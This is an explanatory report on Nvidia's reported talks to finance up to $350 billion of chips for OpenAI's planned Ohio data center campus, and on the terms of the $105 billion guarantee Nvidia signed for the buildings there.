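# Nvidia's reported talks to finance up to $350 billion of chips for OpenAI's Ohio campus

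## What is the Ohio campus, and why does OpenAI need someone else's credit?

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is a planned complex of data centers in Pike County, southern Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has agreed to rent it for 20 years. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will be the only supplier of the computers inside. The project should cost more than $500 billion including the chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report of July 26, 2026, cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars).

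OpenAI loses money and has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders want a financially stronger company to back its commitments. The July report described talks for Nvidia to guarantee about $250 billion of lease and debt obligations and finance up to $350 billion of chips. On August 17, Nvidia signed a smaller guarantee, capped at $105 billion, that covers the buildings but not the chips.

### The site, the companies and the lease

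SB Energy, the developer, expects to put a substantial majority of the campus's buildings on private property next to the U.S. Department of Energy's Portsmouth Site, where the old enrichment plant stands. In April 2026 the department described the project as a data center on leased federal land at the site (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) compared state permit applications with the registration statement that SB Energy filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before a planned sale of shares.

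The same registration statement lists 17 data center buildings with about 8,024 megawatts of computing capacity. Nine of the buildings together have 4,248 megawatts, and the other eight have 3,776. Each building has its own lease with an OpenAI affiliate, so "the lease" the companies refer to is a set of separate leases, and OpenAI's obligations will grow one building at a time.

SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. It belongs to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor run by Masayoshi Son. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), the company started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI infrastructure only in 2025. In June 2026 it was operating about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in California and Texas, but no data centers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SB Energy lost $3.2 billion on sales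 of $139 million in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI, the tenant, and Nvidia, the chip supplier, are both shareholders in the landlord, SB Energy. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it and SoftBank were investing $1 billion in the company, and Nvidia agreed in August to invest another $1.5 billion.

OpenAI and Nvidia both give the length of the lease as 20 years, as does *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, from SB Energy's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave it as ten, which appears to be a mistake. OpenAI (2026) said on August 17 that it will begin paying only as completed capacity becomes available. It expects the first 800 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the campus, in 2028, and the rest in stages through 2032.

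This timing means SB Energy will spend for years before it collects any rent from Ohio. The share sale will cover only a small part of the campus's cost. Latitude Media reports a target of $5 billion to $7 billion, and the sale may slip into 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Lenders will have to provide most of the money for the buildings.

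Much about the site is also unsettled. SB Energy wrote in its filing that two other data center projects were under construction but PORTS-Pike was not. In late October Salley found no proof in the permit records that every facility had final approval or that full-scale construction had begun. On November 18 Pike County (2026) published its officials' proposed terms, including $1.5 billion in payments over time in exchange for property tax exemptions, and asked for public comment before any definitive agreement with SB Energy.

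### Why the campus has two sizes

Some accounts call PORTS-Pike a 10-gigawatt project and others an 8-gigawatt one, but they describe the same plan. Generators would produce 10 gigawatts, of which 8 would reach the computers. The companies write the smaller figure in "IT-gigawatts" (IT-GW). Cooling uses some of the difference, and the rest is lost in transmission and conversion. NVIDIA (2026) says in its press release that at least 10 GW of new generation yields 8 IT-GW of computing capacity.

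The distinction affects the financing because the contracts are written in IT-gigawatts. Nvidia's signed guarantee covers an initial 4.25 IT-GW, which corresponds to the group of nine buildings in SB Energy's filing. Nvidia has an option on the remaining 3.75 IT-GW, which corresponds to the group of eight buildings.

### Who controls the power

OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to run largely on the existing network of AEP, the local electric utility. Everything after that needs new power plants and transmission lines. The largest of these is a 9.2-gigawatt gas-fired plant on land next to the campus. The US government will own it, rather than OpenAI or SB Energy, according to Latitude Media's reading of the registration statement.

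The Journal linked the campus's power supply to Japan's pledge, under a trade deal with the United States, to invest $33 billion in a natural gas plant. US officials have since said the same, according to Axios. The Journal also reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in deciding who would get access to the power, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, though Nvidia's August release lists the Commerce Department among SB Energy's partners in developing the campus. OpenAI was thus competing for a site where the government controlled the scarcest resource, power, and secure financing presumably makes a tenant a better candidate.

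SB Energy wrote in its filing that "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities." It said that a SoftBank affiliate outside SB Energy was developing them and that nobody had yet financed, built or contracted them. The state permit applications that Salley examined describe a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW, less than a fifth of the 9.2 GW. Latitude Media doubts that PJM, the regional grid operator, could supply the full load instead, because its market is already short of capacity. If the gas plant is late, the later buildings and the rent on them will probably be late too.

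### Two separate bills

The cost of a campus like this has two parts. The first is what the industry calls "land, power and shell" (the site, its electricity supply, and the buildings without the computers). At PORTS-Pike, SB Energy pays for this up front and recovers the money through rent. The second is the chips, meaning Nvidia's processors and the networking equipment that connects them. SB Energy's lease doesn't include the chips, so OpenAI, or somebody acting for it, has to pay for them separately.

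The buildings and the computers also age differently. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes the buildings as long-lived infrastructure that can house successive generations of chips. A 20-year lease may therefore outlast several sets of computers, and OpenAI could have to pay for a set more than once.

The July report separated the guarantee of about $250 billion, which was for the data center's lease and debt, from the figure of up to $350 billion, which was for OpenAI's chip purchases. Their sum, $600 billion, is not an estimate of the project's cost. The chip figure is an upper limit, and 20 years of rent can exceed the cost of constructing the buildings because it includes interest and the landlord's profit. The Journal's total was "more than $500 billion".

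### Ratings, loans, leases and guarantees

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. The three large agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch. S&P's grades descend from AAA, and BBB- is the lowest that counts as investment grade. Bonds rated below that are called "high-yield" or "junk" bonds.

Lenders price debt by these grades because interest is all they earn. A shareholder gains if a risky company does brilliantly, but a lender gets the agreed interest and no more, and can lose the principal if the company fails. Suppose a lender sees a 3% chance each year that a borrower will default, and expects to lose half of its money in that event. The expected loss is 1.5% a year, and the lender needs at least that much extra interest to break even. On $100 billion of debt this comes to $1.5 billion a year. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

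An investment-grade rating also gives a company a much larger pool of bond buyers. *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* (鲍, 2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, explains that insurers, banks and other cautious investors often have to stick to investment-grade bonds. But investors can still demand more interest than a rating implies, as the same article notes happened soon after SpaceX issued bonds in the summer of 2026, when they traded at a wider spread (a higher interest premium).

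Three kinds of contract come up throughout the Ohio story:

- In a loan, the lender hands over money now, and the borrower owes it back with interest whatever becomes of the thing it bought.
- In a lease, the owner keeps the property and the tenant pays to use it for a fixed term. A long lease weighs on the tenant much as debt does, and the owner can borrow against the promised rent.
- In a guarantee, a third party promises to pay if somebody else fails to. No money moves on the day of signing, and if all goes well none ever does. A parent who co-signs a student's rental contract has given a guarantee.

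For the Ohio buildings, SB Energy borrows to build, OpenAI rents, and Nvidia guarantees part of the rent. SB Energy's loan repayments come from OpenAI's rent, so OpenAI's credit affects the interest rate even though OpenAI is not the borrower. Once Nvidia has promised to cover losses, the bank can rely on Nvidia's credit as well. For the chips, the July report used the vaguer term "financing", which could mean a loan, a lease or a guarantee.

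### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

OpenAI is growing very fast, but its losses exceed its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which draws on accounts in several newspapers, reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September.

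The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion. But an operating loss differs from cash spent, partly because share-based pay uses no cash. The better guide to cash spending is OpenAI's own projection, which is $278 billion through 2030, according to Shilov's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026). OpenAI will have to raise that money from investors or lenders.

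Most of it will go on computing. OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute spending in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The brokerage Bernstein estimated a lower sum, $614 billion by 2030, from the agreements OpenAI has disclosed. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) lists the largest of them: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, mostly over five to eight years. Bernstein expects the annual bill to peak at $184 billion in 2031, more than three and a half times OpenAI's current annual revenue. Its estimate assumes every contract runs to schedule. Delays and cancellations would lower the bill or push it back, and OpenAI generally owes money only as suppliers deliver capacity.

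On July 12, 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, and named OpenAI as a key credit risk, according to 董 in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. About half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future business comes from OpenAI. S&P reasoned that if OpenAI got into trouble, Oracle would be left with data centers it could not fill. SB Energy would face the same risk in Ohio with far fewer financial resources.

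OpenAI's bankers are more hopeful. In September they were pressing the agencies to give both OpenAI and Anthropic an investment-grade rating, according to Rao (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*. 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级* reports that they point to fast-growing revenue, large cash reserves and strong demand. A private valuation of close to a trillion dollars also gives lenders some comfort, because the company can sell shares to pay its debts. But bad news that put repayment in doubt would also lower the share price, so the company might not be able to raise that money when lenders needed it.

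OpenAI lacks an investment-grade rating because no major agency is known to have rated it. In late November, the finance blogger 用钱之道 (2026) was still guessing in *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平* what rating it might get. AIR Platforms, a small start-up, rated OpenAI below investment grade and Anthropic above it in October, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026), but its opinion matters little to funds that must follow the big agencies. OpenAI's losses and commitments also make the top grades hard to justify for now.

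OpenAI says it will pay the Ohio rent out of revenue, cash flow from future growth, and capital from investors. A lender has to trust that much of this money will come in over 20 years. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes Nvidia's SEC filing, which lists "OpenAI achieving a satisfactory credit rating" as one of the events that would end the guarantee early.

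## What was reported about the $350 billion, and was it ever agreed?

No agreement for Nvidia to finance chips for OpenAI's Ohio campus had become public as of December 5, 2026. The $350 billion figure comes from two news reports, both based on unnamed sources. The June 2026 report gave it as the amount OpenAI might need to raise for chips and servers. The July report gave it as the upper limit on the chip purchases that Nvidia was discussing financing.

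### June: a bill for OpenAI

On June 9 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to lease the whole campus, citing two people with direct knowledge of the discussions. Dey (2026) summarized the story for Reuters in *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports*. The campus could cost at least $500 billion at current prices for chips, labor, power and other inputs. Nvidia would supply hardware and guarantee both OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing. Dey gave no separate figure for the chips.

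Lee reported in *OpenAI in Final Talks to Lease $500 Billion, 10-Gigawatt AI Data Center*, a fuller account of the same story, that OpenAI might have to raise another $350 billion for chips, servers and similar equipment, on top of the rent. OpenAI was reviewing ways to pay for the chips, but it was unclear whether Nvidia or any other outside company would help. The support that The Information attributed to Nvidia in June was therefore for the lease and the construction, not for the chips.

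Lee also reported that many people in the industry saw Nvidia's offer to OpenAI as a response to Google, its main rival in AI chips. Google had agreed to guarantee data center loans and lease payments for Anthropic on condition that Anthropic buy Google's processors. Nvidia had often said it was willing to support its customers' financing, but it had never directly guaranteed a project of this size.

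Accounts of the June story differ on how firm the plans were. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its biggest data center yet* said negotiations were continuing and plans could change. Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land* said Nvidia had "reportedly agreed" to back the lease and the project financing. That was an overstatement, because Reuters had written only that a deal could include Nvidia's backing, and Nvidia signed nothing until almost ten weeks later.

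### July: Nvidia joins the chip talks

The Wall Street Journal's July 26 report was the first to link Nvidia to financing the chips. A Reuters story in The Straits Times mentioned the financing only briefly, saying that the guarantee of about $250 billion would not cover the chips and that Nvidia "was also discussing financing OpenAI's chip purchases worth up to US$350 billion".

Outlook Business, summarizing the Journal's article, describes the chip financing as a separate arrangement still under discussion. It says that the terms of the guarantee had not been settled and that people familiar with the matter thought the deal could fall through. Noqta (2026), which also summarizes the article, adds that the negotiations were at an early stage. Reuters described OpenAI as being in "advanced talks" over the site, but that phrase referred to the lease. OpenAI could be close to agreeing on the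 lease and still be far from agreeing on how to pay for the chips.

Neither company confirmed any of this. Reuters contacted Nvidia and OpenAI outside business hours and got no reply. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* reported that representatives of both had no immediate comment the next day.

Most articles about the $350 billion summarize the Journal's report, so their number can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Axios credited both Bloomberg and the Journal with reporting the guarantee, but *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) credited the chip figure to the Journal alone. The Information's earlier story supports the size of the bill, but not Nvidia's role in financing it.

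There is still good reason to believe the talks took place, because much of what the two news organizations reported about the campus later proved correct, including the 20-year lease, Nvidia's backing and the plan to open the first 800 megawatts in 2028. The amounts are less reliable. The Journal's $250 billion figure for the guarantee had fallen to $105 billion three weeks later, and the $350 billion figure came from the same stage of the negotiations as the $250 billion one.

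### The missing terms

The published accounts leave out nearly everything that a lender would want to know about the chip financing:

- They do not establish whose money it would be. Reuters wrote that Nvidia was discussing "financing" the purchases, which suggests that Nvidia would provide the funds. Noqta wrote that the two companies were discussing financing for them, in which case a bank or an investment fund might lend the money and Nvidia might only help to arrange it.
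- They do not state whether OpenAI would get a loan, a lease or a guarantee.
- They do not settle how much of the bill the financing would cover. Reuters applied "up to" to the value of the purchases, while Outlook Business applied it to the financing deal. If OpenAI bought $350 billion of chips and paid a fifth of the price itself, it would need only $280 billion of financing. (The one-fifth is only an illustration.)
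- They do not make clear how many years of purchases the figure includes. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, wrote that the purchases could total $350 billion "across the life of the project". That could include replacements for the original chips. The summaries from July give no period.
- They give no repayment schedule, no interest rate and no security (the property a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying). The chips themselves would be the obvious security, but nobody reported that the companies had discussed it.

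Nvidia's risk depends on these terms, which the phrase "financing OpenAI's chip purchases" does not specify. Suppose OpenAI borrowed the full $350 billion and then failed. If Nvidia had made the loan, it could lose whatever OpenAI still owed, less the resale value of any chips it recovered. If outside investors had made the loan and Nvidia had guaranteed the first tenth of their losses, Nvidia would lose at most $35 billion. Without that guarantee, Nvidia would lose nothing on the loan and would already have been paid in full for its chips.

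### Common misreadings

The July report described financing of up to $350 billion for chips that Nvidia itself would sell. If Nvidia lent the money, OpenAI would use it to buy the chips from Nvidia and would still owe the loan. The whole sum would not be due at once, because the buildings are to open in stages.

Nvidia had not committed to either the $250 billion or the $350 billion, so it is also wrong to add them and call the total a $600 billion commitment by Nvidia. The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing* pointed out in July that Nvidia would not be handing over cash under the guarantee. The money for the chips might have come from other lenders.

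Some headlines and captions described the guarantee as an investment. *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) had an alternative headline for Apple News in which Nvidia "could invest $250bn". After the signing, Fortune (2026) correctly reported a guarantee of up to $105 billion but captioned a photograph "Nvidia's $105 billion investment". The investment Nvidia announced was a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

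The $105 billion and the $250 billion it replaced were both for the buildings, so the change was not a cut to the $350 billion in chip financing. Nobody has reported a revised figure for the chips.

### August: a signed guarantee without the chips

Investors reacted badly to the July report. Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% late the next morning, according to Axios, and the price of insuring its bonds against default had its largest intraday jump since that insurance began trading actively the previous November. The guarantee and the chip financing became news on the same day, so it is unclear from the market's reaction which worried investors more.

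Nvidia then reduced the guarantee. The Journal reported a first cut on August 14, according to Fortune, and the companies announced the final version on August 17. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper summarizing the Journal's coverage, wrote that Nvidia had first planned to back OpenAI's commitment for the full 10 gigawatts. The companies reworked the plan in the final days to address investors' concerns. Those concerns led Nvidia to shrink a guarantee that might never cost it anything, so they would presumably also apply to a large loan for chips.

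The signed agreement covers land, power and the building shell. In its quarterly results of August 26, Nvidia listed the Ohio deal as having secured such capacity "to host NVIDIA compute". The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* summarizes Nvidia's SEC filing from the same month and lists data center, power and transmission costs under the guarantee, but no chip costs.

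Press accounts that week still treated the chip financing as a separate matter. On the day of the announcement, Lilly wrote that Nvidia and OpenAI were "reportedly engaged in separate discussions" about it and repeated the figure of up to $350 billion. A day later, The Free Press Journal wrote that Nvidia "has discussed financing" the purchases, but gave no amount. The Journal's wording leaves unclear whether the two sides were still talking.

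Euronext reported that Nvidia has the exclusive right to supply chips for the whole campus, but The Free Press Journal reported that this right covers only the first half. The newspaper also reported that Nvidia expects to sell hundreds of billions of dollars of chips into the first phase. Those sales depend on OpenAI placing orders, and OpenAI has not explained publicly how it will pay for orders on that scale.

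### September to December: no announcement

Nvidia published its next quarterly results on November 17. By then Jensen Huang, who had publicly defended the Ohio guarantee, had resigned as chief executive. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the company's first earnings call since his departure.

Figures from that week make it very unlikely that Nvidia had guaranteed a $350 billion chip debt. Its guarantees for all its partners could cost it at most $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that was for construction connected with OpenAI, which leaves no more than $13 billion for all other guarantees, a small fraction of $350 billion.

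A loan or a lease from Nvidia would not count toward that total. But a deal of the reported size would be hard to keep quiet. $350 billion is about three times Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, which was $115.8 billion. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose commitments that matter to investors, and this one plainly would. Nvidia had also publicized its other arrangements for the campus, the guarantee and the stake in SB Energy. A small first step, such as financing the chips in a single building, would be easier to miss.

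Less information is available from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 8, the day before The Information's story. A confidential filing lets a company begin the SEC's review without making its documents public. The landlord, SB Energy, has a public registration statement, but it would not necessarily mention a chip deal between OpenAI and Nvidia.

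The companies may still be negotiating even though they have not announced a deal, or they may have dropped the idea after the market's reaction in July. SB Energy's lenders needed to know early who would guarantee the rent, but OpenAI does not need chips in Ohio until the first buildings are nearly ready, in 2028, so it has little reason to fix loan terms two years ahead.

Outside investors might also finance the chips. In August Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. But Nvidia listed this plan separately from the Ohio campus and described it as still "subject to definitive agreements".

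Nvidia and OpenAI have left a large plan unsigned before. In September 2025 they announced that OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion. More than two months later, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Roytburg, 2025). A letter of intent sets out what the parties hope to agree on and usually isn't binding. The companies have not announced even a letter of intent for the Ohio chips.

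## What did Nvidia guarantee for the buildings?

Nvidia promised SB Energy, the landlord, that it would cover a defined loss on nine of the Ohio data centers if OpenAI fails to pay for them or becomes insolvent. The guarantee covers parts of the rent and power bills, but not the chips, and has a stated limit of $105 billion across all nine.

Nvidia set out the terms in two SEC filings. It disclosed the deal on August 17, 2026 in an 8-K, the form US companies use to report important events between quarterly reports. On August 26, Nvidia (2026) attached the standard text of the guarantee to its quarterly report, or 10-Q, for the period to July 26. Each lease has its own guarantee based on this text. Nvidia blacked out many of the numbers and several whole clauses in the published text.

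The contract is a "residual value guaranty" rather than an ordinary rent guarantee. Nvidia promises that each building will be worth at least an agreed amount without OpenAI as a tenant. If a new tenant or buyer pays less, Nvidia pays the difference.

### What triggers a payment

Nvidia's guarantee is triggered if OpenAI fails to make payments under a lease or if its insolvency leads to a default under a lease, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), which reviewed the 8-K on the day Nvidia filed it.

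Under the standard text, a missed payment counts only if the time allowed to fix it has run out and SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to do so. SB Energy must first notify Nvidia of the default, and Nvidia may pay on OpenAI's behalf to keep the lease in force, though it doesn't have to. A late rent payment or a bad year at OpenAI would therefore not trigger the guarantee by itself.

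Nvidia also owes nothing for a shortfall until SB Energy has finished the building and met the lease's "ready for service" conditions, even if OpenAI has already failed. If finishing a building no longer made commercial sense, SB Energy and Nvidia could agree to abandon it, and the guarantee for that building would end. These terms leave most of the construction risk with SB Energy and its lenders.

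### How the shortfall is measured

Each guarantee has a "guaranteed minimum value" set in a schedule attached to the contract. Nvidia pays roughly the gap between that minimum and "amounts recovered through a replacement lease or sale," according to the basic formula from the 8-K quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026).

Suppose the guaranteed minimum for a building is $100. If SB Energy recovers $60 by leasing it to another tenant, Nvidia pays the remaining $40. If SB Energy recovers $100 or more, Nvidia pays nothing, and if SB Energy can't find a tenant, Nvidia pays the full $100.

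A replacement lease is harder to value than a sale because the rent arrives over many years. The contract includes a discount rate, presumably to convert future rent into today's value. If a new tenant agreed to pay $10 a year for ten years, the rent would total $100 but be worth only about $77 today at a discount rate of 5%, or $67 at 8%. With a minimum of $100, Nvidia would owe about $23 at the 5% rate and $33 at the 8% rate. Nvidia redacted the actual rate.

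The minimum value consists of data center, power and transmission costs. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia's public explanation of the deal, describes the support as "defined portions of lease and power payments" plus a residual-value commitment, and says it does not cover the full cost of the site.

The parent of OpenAI's tenant company also guarantees the lease. While SB Energy claims from Nvidia, it must also pursue that parent and any insurance for lost rent. Whatever it collects from them reduces Nvidia's maximum liability dollar for dollar. For certain continuing costs under the lease, SB Energy must use up OpenAI's security deposit and any reserve set aside for debt payments before it claims from Nvidia.

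### Nvidia's choices after a default

Once SB Energy gives notice that a trigger has occurred, Nvidia has a fixed period to check the claim, during which it must pay certain costs. Before the period ends, it can choose among five courses:

- It can take over the lease, or name another company to do so.
- It can require SB Energy to look for a replacement tenant.
- It can have SB Energy put the building up for sale.
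- It can let the lease end.
- It can put off the decision for up to a year, while continuing to pay specified costs.

If Nvidia took over the lease, no shortfall payment would be due, and Nvidia would control a finished building with a power supply, which it could offer to another customer. But Nvidia, or whichever company it named, would owe the rent as tenant. Nvidia warned investors in the 10-Q that it might "assume long-term lease obligations". It is unclear from the published text whether that rent would count toward the $105 billion.

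Re-letting or selling the data center carries a different risk, because Nvidia would depend on what a new tenant or buyer would pay for a very large site in rural Ohio just after its main tenant had failed. The longer it took to find one, the longer some of Nvidia's obligations could continue.

### The cap and the timetable

The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could owe under all the initial guarantees combined, and it doesn't expect to pay anything close to that in the normal course of business. It owes nothing under them today. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first of the nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which starts at the end of January 2028, and says the guarantees will phase in between 2028 and 2030.

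If all nine buildings had equal guarantees, each would account for about $11.7 billion. Nvidia's maximum exposure would then be about $35 billion after the third building opened. (The real amounts probably differ, because the published text refers to a schedule with a figure for each guarantee.)

Nvidia's exposure on each building should also shrink over the 20-year lease as OpenAI pays rent. OpenAI will have started paying rent on the first buildings before the last ones open, so if the $105 billion is the sum of nine starting amounts, Nvidia's exposure will always be below that total.

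Nvidia might still owe more than $105 billion. For each building, the contract limits its liability to an amount in the schedule "plus" another item, whose name Nvidia redacted. Some of Nvidia's payments toward continuing lease costs also would not count toward that limit. The 8-K describes the total obligation as "cumulatively capped", so the $105 billion may already include these extras, but the public text doesn't confirm this.

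### What ends the guarantee

Each guarantee lasts at most 20 years. It ends sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease as its terms allow, or if someone pays the full shortfall after a default. OpenAI can also replace Nvidia's support with a bank guarantee, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or a surety bond (a similar promise, usually from an insurer) if the issuer's credit rating is high enough.

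The guarantee also ends if OpenAI's tenant company, that company's parent or a replacement tenant reaches a specified credit rating. SB Energy's lenders need Nvidia's credit only until OpenAI's own credit is good enough. State of AI calls the guarantee "a substitute credit rating with a twenty year outside date".

The release appears to be permanent. Under the contract, the guarantee would "automatically terminate", and nothing in the published text would restore it after a downgrade. If OpenAI earned the required rating in 2029 and lost it in 2031, lenders could be left with a weaker tenant and no support from Nvidia for the remaining 17 or so years. They may have negotiated protection, such as a requirement that OpenAI hold the rating for some time, but Nvidia redacted the details of the clause. It also redacted three other events that would end the guarantee.

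### OpenAI's promise to repay

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any amount Nvidia pays under the guarantees. In the earlier example, OpenAI would owe Nvidia the $40. Nvidia can seek the money only from OpenAI's tenant company and that company's parent. Nvidia's claim ranks behind SB Energy's until SB Energy has received the full shortfall.

This makes Nvidia's payment more like an involuntary loan to OpenAI than a gift. However, State of AI points out that OpenAI would owe Nvidia this money only after failing to pay its rent. Nvidia acknowledges that it "may not recover amounts promptly or in full."

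### What Nvidia gets in return

According to the 10-Q, in return for the guarantees, the site will host only Nvidia's AI infrastructure, "subject to limited exceptions". Under the standard text, this exclusivity lasts at least 20 years from the start of each lease. Nvidia has not published the exceptions, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI could, for example, install a small number of chips of its own design.

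Exclusivity in the standard text applies to "the Premises", meaning the property under that lease. This may explain why press accounts disagree about whether Nvidia has exclusive rights to the whole campus or only its first half. Nvidia says it has exclusive rights to the entire campus, but the published contract establishes them only for buildings with a guarantee. A separate agreement may cover the rest.

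It is also unclear whether exclusivity would continue if a guarantee ended early. OpenAI might earn its rating two years into a lease, which would release Nvidia from the guarantee with 18 years of exclusivity still to run. The exclusivity clause is part of the guarantee, so it might end too. But the contract also refers to a letter agreement between Nvidia and another party, whose name Nvidia redacted, and that agreement could preserve exclusivity.

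Nvidia also has an option to support the remaining 3.75 IT-GW (the 10-Q rounds this to 3.8). It alone decides whether to do so, and it can add the support in phases. If Nvidia supports all of it at the same amount per gigawatt, the $105 billion ceiling would rise by about $93 billion, to roughly $198 billion. Nvidia has not published a figure, and the terms for the later buildings could differ.

Nvidia announced a separate $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, the developer, on the same day as the guarantees. Nvidia pays cash for a stake that will gain or lose value with the company, whereas the guarantees cost it nothing unless OpenAI defaults.

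Nvidia said the money would support SB Energy's growth and its commitments to the Ohio community. The press release does not include Nvidia's percentage stake in the company or the price per share. The investment is less than a third of 1% of the campus's reported cost, so it will not pay for much of the construction.

### Nvidia's earlier guarantees

Nvidia had guaranteed data center leases before, but for much smaller amounts. The tenants were "AI clouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. Nvidia's first disclosed guarantee, in late 2025, covered up to $860 million, according to State of AI, and by January 2026 the total had reached $3.5 billion.

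The maximum guarantee in Ohio is 30 times that total, and it depends on a single customer. It also runs for 20 years, while the AI clouds are paying off the leases behind the earlier guarantees over five to seven years.

In the earlier deals, the partners placed $712 million in escrow, where a third party holds the money until certain conditions are met. This amount would cover about a fifth of Nvidia's maximum loss. Nvidia also received warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. It has not disclosed any escrow or warrants for Ohio. The contract mentions a security deposit from OpenAI, but the published text doesn't give the amount.

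With Ohio included, Nvidia put its maximum exposure under all guarantees at $108.5 billion in August.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July, Nvidia's guarantee was reported to be about $250 billion. On August 14, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had cut it to "less than $120 billion", according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). The guarantee signed three days later was for $105 billion.

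Under the revised proposal, meant to ease investors' concerns, Nvidia would initially support only half of the project and decide about the rest later, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*.

The three figures cover different amounts of capacity, so the last column divides each one by its capacity in gigawatts. The per-gigawatt results don't come from the companies.

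| Date | Guarantee | Capacity covered | Amount per IT-GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 26 (reported) | About $250 billion | Whole campus, 8 IT-GW | About $31 billion |
| August 14 (reported) | Less than $120 billion | Half the campus, about 4 IT-GW | Less than $30 billion |
| August 17 (signed) | Up to $105 billion | First phase, 4.25 IT-GW | About $25 billion |

Scaling the original $250 billion from 8 IT-GW to the first phase's 4.25 IT-GW gives about $133 billion. On this calculation, about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction comes from covering only the first phase, and the remaining $28 billion comes from covering 21% less per gigawatt.

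The 21% is rough because the $250 billion was approximate and reportedly covered lease and debt obligations, while the signed guarantee covers a shortfall after the buildings are re-let or sold. If the $250 billion included payments Nvidia would have owed no matter how much the buildings could fetch, its risk per gigawatt fell by more than 21%.

Nvidia can also reverse most of the cut by choosing to support the second phase. It now has time to see whether OpenAI pays its rent and whether demand for computing holds up. Meanwhile, SB Energy may have to finance the other eight buildings without Nvidia's credit or wait for Nvidia to decide.

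### What Nvidia has not disclosed

Nvidia's quarterly report left out the schedule of guaranteed minimum values. It also redacted the credit rating that would release Nvidia from the guarantee and the detailed formula for calculating a shortfall. The day after the announcement, Universal Asset Owners had expected the report to reveal the minimum values and the rating.

The schedule determines how quickly Nvidia's risk declines. Suppose two guarantees have the same headline cap of $100. In one, the guaranteed minimum falls evenly from $100 to zero over 20 years, and in the other it stays at $100 for the first decade. If OpenAI defaults after ten years and SB Energy recovers $40 from a new tenant, Nvidia would owe $10 under the first guarantee, because the minimum has fallen to $50, and $60 under the second.

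Under the published text, the cap applies to the shortfall that Nvidia pays after money from a new tenant or buyer is counted. This settles one question that State of AI raised on August 17. The agreed minimums could therefore total more than $105 billion without Nvidia's payments reaching the cap, provided that new tenants or buyers covered enough of the total. It is impossible to tell without the schedule whether the minimums exceed that amount.

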